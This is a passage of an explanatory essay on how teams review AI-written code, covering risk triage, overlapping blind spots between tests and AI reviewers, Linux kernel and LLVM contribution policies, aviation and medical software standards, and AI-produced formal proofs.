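This requires sorting the changes before anyone reads them. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the safe-looking ones, and reads the dangerous ones carefully. Osmani also describes a study of 33,707 pull requests by agents, in which researchers could predict from file types and the size of a change which ones would take a lot of reviewing. But a change that takes little reviewing can still be dangerous, since the leaking link could be in a very short one.

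The calculation leaves out some costs and benefits. Review delays a release, but a reviewer who reads the export code learns how it works, which may save hours if the export later slows down the checkout. The shop may also be legally required to protect its customers' data, whether or not doing so saves money.

### Checks that miss the same faults

In the example, the AI reviewer catches half of the faults that the tests missed. A team couldn't assume that rate just because its reviewer caught half of an ordinary mix of faults. If the same model wrote the code, the tests and the review, the reviewer may overlook the same faults that the tests missed.

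The table shows what happens when a check with a blind spot catches only 10% of the remaining faults instead of 50%.

| Situation | Faults reaching the person | Faults the person stops | Faults reaching users | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spots | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $6,250 |
| AI reviewer misses what the tests missed | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | $3,472 |
| Person misses what the AI reviewer missed | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.4 | $31,250 |
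| Both | 2.9 | 0.29 | 2.6 | $17,361 |

When automated checks miss the same faults, human review becomes more valuable because more faults are left for a person to find. If the person also misses those faults, perhaps from relying on the AI reviewer's summary, human review becomes a very expensive way to stop a fault. When both problems occur, 2.6 faults a week reach users, more than three times the 0.8 that the team expects from multiplying the checks' separate miss rates. A team can measure how much its checks overlap by planting known faults in a few changes and recording which checks catch each one.

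Some evidence suggests that different AI reviewers notice different things. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none were flagged by all four. Osmani concludes that a team should run two tools with different strengths.

The low overlap is less reassuring about the faults that remain. Suppose two reviewers each find 10 real faults, with one in common. If they searched independently, the second found a tenth of the first's faults, which suggests that it finds about a tenth of all faults and that there are about 100 in total. So either the four tools missed many faults, or many of the places they flagged weren't faulty.

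Teams can also use several models to reduce false alarms. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) reports that Linux developers run several leading models on each proposed change to filter out invented problems. Requiring two models to agree would probably make the warnings more accurate, but in the four-tool trial it would have discarded 93.4% of the flagged places, including any real faults among them.

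### Open-source rules: a person who answers for the code

Linux kernel maintainers agreed on the principles of their AI policy at a summit in 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they insisted that a human be accountable for every change, did not want purely machine-generated submissions, and expected contributors to disclose their tools. The written policy came out with Linux 7.0.

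The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the person who submits a change responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code in it. That person must add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence. Agents may not add this line, because only a human can legally give that certification.

The rules also cover agents that look for bugs. For any nontrivial bug, the agent should try to write a small program that triggers it, and should stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise it must write a fix, build it, check that it works, and state plainly anything it couldn't test. It must leave the submission to a person. One stated reason is that maintainers currently spend too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

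A second document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers larger contributions from any tool. Contributors should disclose which tools they used, what they asked for, which parts the tools produced and how they tested the result. They must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Each maintainer can treat the change like any other, demand extra tests, give it lower priority or reject it.

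The kernel's disclosure rules have changed quickly. The mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) quotes the original rule, which required contributors to name the agent and the model version in an "Assisted-by" line. A later version of the documentation required only the word "LLM" (large language model), and by November 2026 the requirement was gone.

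Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had defended the disclosure line in the same thread because he could see from it when to review a change as AI-written. But too few people used it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman came to support removing it.

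Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, but they now expect the explanation in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes to reviewers. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-written code was responsible. That is a real loss for anyone studying faults, although the labels for AI use were already poor data for that purpose, because they appeared on 10% of commits when far more probably involved AI.

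LLVM, a large collection of software for building compilers, also has a human-in-the-loop rule. Its maintainers adopted the rule after seeing more AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors must read everything an AI tool produced before asking anyone else to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. They also label changes that contain a substantial amount of AI-generated material. As with the kernel's cover letters, the label is meant to help reviewers, not to record which code came from AI.

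Under LLVM's policy, a contribution should also be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. By this standard, maintainers can turn down a correct change if it is long and hardly anyone needs it. The policy cites a machine-checked proof attached to a pull request as one strong sign of value, since it spares the reviewer some of the work.

LLVM and Linux treat AI reviewers differently. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, including tools that post review comments no person has checked. It exempts a bot that maintains some build files. Linux developers have an AI review bot and, Posch reports, money to run Meta's models on incoming changes.

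Both projects also reject some AI-written code for reasons unrelated to its quality. Kroah-Hartman announced in August 2026 that he would reject AI-generated changes to the kernel's staging section, except confirmed fixes for real security holes. The Russian-language report *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026) explains that maintainers leave easy tasks there so that newcomers can learn. LLVM likewise forbids using AI for issues labelled as good first tasks. An agent might finish all these tasks in a day, but the projects would then have fewer people able to review agents' code later.

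All of these rules depend on trust. A careless contributor can easily sign code that nobody has read. Maintainers can ask the contributor a question and judge the answer, but that takes more of their time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up part of the job because of the volume of low-quality AI submissions.

### Company rules

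Companies can enforce rules in ways that volunteers can't, because they control who may merge and release code. Their rules vary widely. Google requires an engineer's approval, while one team at OpenAI made human code review optional. After an outage, Amazon began requiring a second person for access to live systems.

Written rules don't guarantee that people review the code. Osmani reports that Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied 22,000 developers and found that merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Osmani suspects that nobody decided on this and that reviewers couldn't keep up. AI tools can review some of the code that people don't. At Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, an AI review tool raised the share of pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%.

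Osmani recommends that a team review a change only after its author has explained its purpose, kept it small, and supplied test results and proof that somebody ran the code. Osmani also suggests attaching the agent's reasons and the alternatives it rejected. Agents usually produce this reasoning while they work and then discard it, so reviewers have to reconstruct it from the code.

Some firms also have to meet outside rules, such as the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard for businesses that handle card payments. Its fourth version requires them to review custom software for weaknesses before release. If they review it by hand, the reviewer must know secure programming and be someone other than the author, and management must approve the change. When an agent wrote the code, it is unclear who counts as the author, so the operator might qualify as an independent reviewer even though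 nobody else had looked at the code.

### Aviation and medical standards

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that software in airliners is safe enough. How much evidence it requires depends on the worst effect a fault could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Number of objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
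| A | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor inconvenience | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

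The last column is easier to understand with the shop's download link:

```python
if logged_in and order.account == customer.account:
    send_file()
```

One test with a customer's own order runs both statements, which would be enough at level C. At level B, the developers would also need a test where the shop refuses, such as one with a visitor who isn't logged in. At level A, they would have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they would also need to test a logged-in customer requesting somebody else's order, which would expose the leak.

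But if an agent had left out the second condition, tests could run all the remaining code and still miss the fault. DO-178C deals with this by requiring developers to derive their tests from written requirements. That offers little protection, even at level A, if nobody wrote down that customers may see only their own orders.

Where the standard calls for independent verification, it also requires different people to write a piece of code and its tests. This rule was written with people in mind, so a developer who used one agent to write the code and a second to write the tests would have to persuade the regulator that the second agent counts as independent. That would be difficult if both agents used the same model.

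The international standard IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes by the harm it could cause. Class A software can't cause unacceptable harm, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could cause a serious injury or death. Developers must document a detailed design for each unit of a class C program, but they can skip this and several other steps for class A.

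When choosing the class, developers must assume that the software will fail. To move a drug pump to a lower class, its maker has to show that something outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the dose, would prevent the harm. The maker can't justify the move by arguing that its coding agent rarely makes mistakes, although in the costing example fewer faults did make human review less worthwhile.

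Neither standard bans AI-written code. Both were written before coding agents existed, and both require evidence about the program and how its developers checked it. An agent can produce much of that evidence, including designs, tests and the links between requirements and code, but the manufacturer remains responsible for it.

### Proof as a standard

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. It used to be too expensive for almost everybody. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

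In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work built on existing tests and uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. Claude sometimes had to repair the code before it could prove anything about it.

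The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing finds many faults but cannot try every possible input, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different files of 100 bytes. A proof can cover all of them. For example, if the code checks that a position lies within a list before reading from it, one argument rules out reading past the end for every possible file.

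*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project's output at a billion lines. A proof checker examines each step, so nobody needs to read the proofs, which are too long for a person to read by either count.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries, with inputs below 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the test programs exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled versions of the same libraries.

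A library could also pass while giving wrong answers. For example, one that unpacks compressed files would never crash if it returned an empty file every time.

Anthropic and Theorem could choose one property for all 123 libraries because hardly anyone wants software to crash. The shop has no such ready-made property for its export. Someone might write this one in Lean:

```lean
theorem only_own_orders (c : Customer) (o : Order)
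    (h : o ∈ exportFor c) : o.account = c.account
```

In words, the theorem is that every order in a customer's file belongs to that customer's account. This rules out the leak, but an export that is always empty also satisfies it, so the shop needs a second theorem that no order is missing. Even with both, all three employees who share a company account could download everything, which the company might not want. The shop's owner can decide whether to allow that but probably can't read Lean, and an agent translating the theorems could repeat a mistake it made in writing them.

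In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about AI-written proofs in general. They work for a company that sells verification, and they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a program in formal languages, which led to 16 pull requests with bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the program is correct.

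A proof also relies on whatever the program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. In the shop's case, a correct `exportFor` wouldn't stop the web server from keeping a copy of one customer's file and sending it to the next customer.

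### Must people still read the code?

One side of this dispute wants people to spend their time specifying what a program must do and watching how it behaves. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that if people have to understand each codebase, their work grows in proportion to the number of codebases, however good their tools are. For some kinds of task, they can write one general specification and reuse it. When translating programs into another language, for example, the new version must always do what the old one did. The argument is persuasive for such tasks, but the shop's export needs its own decisions about tax and cancelled orders.

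Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that the shift is also happening because agents leave people with a poorer understanding of their programs, so engineers need some other assurance that those programs work. *The End of Code Review* takes a similar position on ordinary changes.

Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who runs 20 to 30 agents, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand, has an automatic system check each change before it merges, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani finds this sensible for one expert working alone, but thinks a team with many users would get into trouble by copying it. For such a team, Osmani would let machines do most of the reading and have people review the changes that could do serious harm.

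Others require a person to read the code and take responsibility for it, as the Linux kernel and LLVM do. Linux creator Linus Torvalds opposes bans on AI tools but expects developers to understand what they submit, according to Linuxiac. A person reading the code may also notice a requirement that everybody forgot, which matters because tests, AI reviewers and proofs all work much better when the requirement is written down.

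This argument depends on people reading attentively. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which the same reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less over time. Their own data show fewer agent pull requests merging without human review, so reviews may have become more common but less thorough. They also built a theory from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review. According to the theory, whether agents improve or harm software depends on the expertise of the people involved and how a team organises its reviews. The theory is based on what practitioners wrote and still needs testing, but it fits the costing example, where the value of a human reviewer ranged from considerable to almost nothing.

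Signing off on a release and reading its code also serve different purposes. A signature gives customers and regulators a named person to hold responsible, even if that person approved only the requirements and the checks, while reading catches faults whether or not the reader signs anything. A firm could therefore require a signature on every release but a careful reading only of the code that handles logins, payments and private data.

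That rule would cover the shop's leak, and either side's method could stop it. Someone could require in advance that the shop refuse requests for another customer's file, or notice the missing check while reading the finished code. The first method works only if someone thinks of the leak before the agent starts work.
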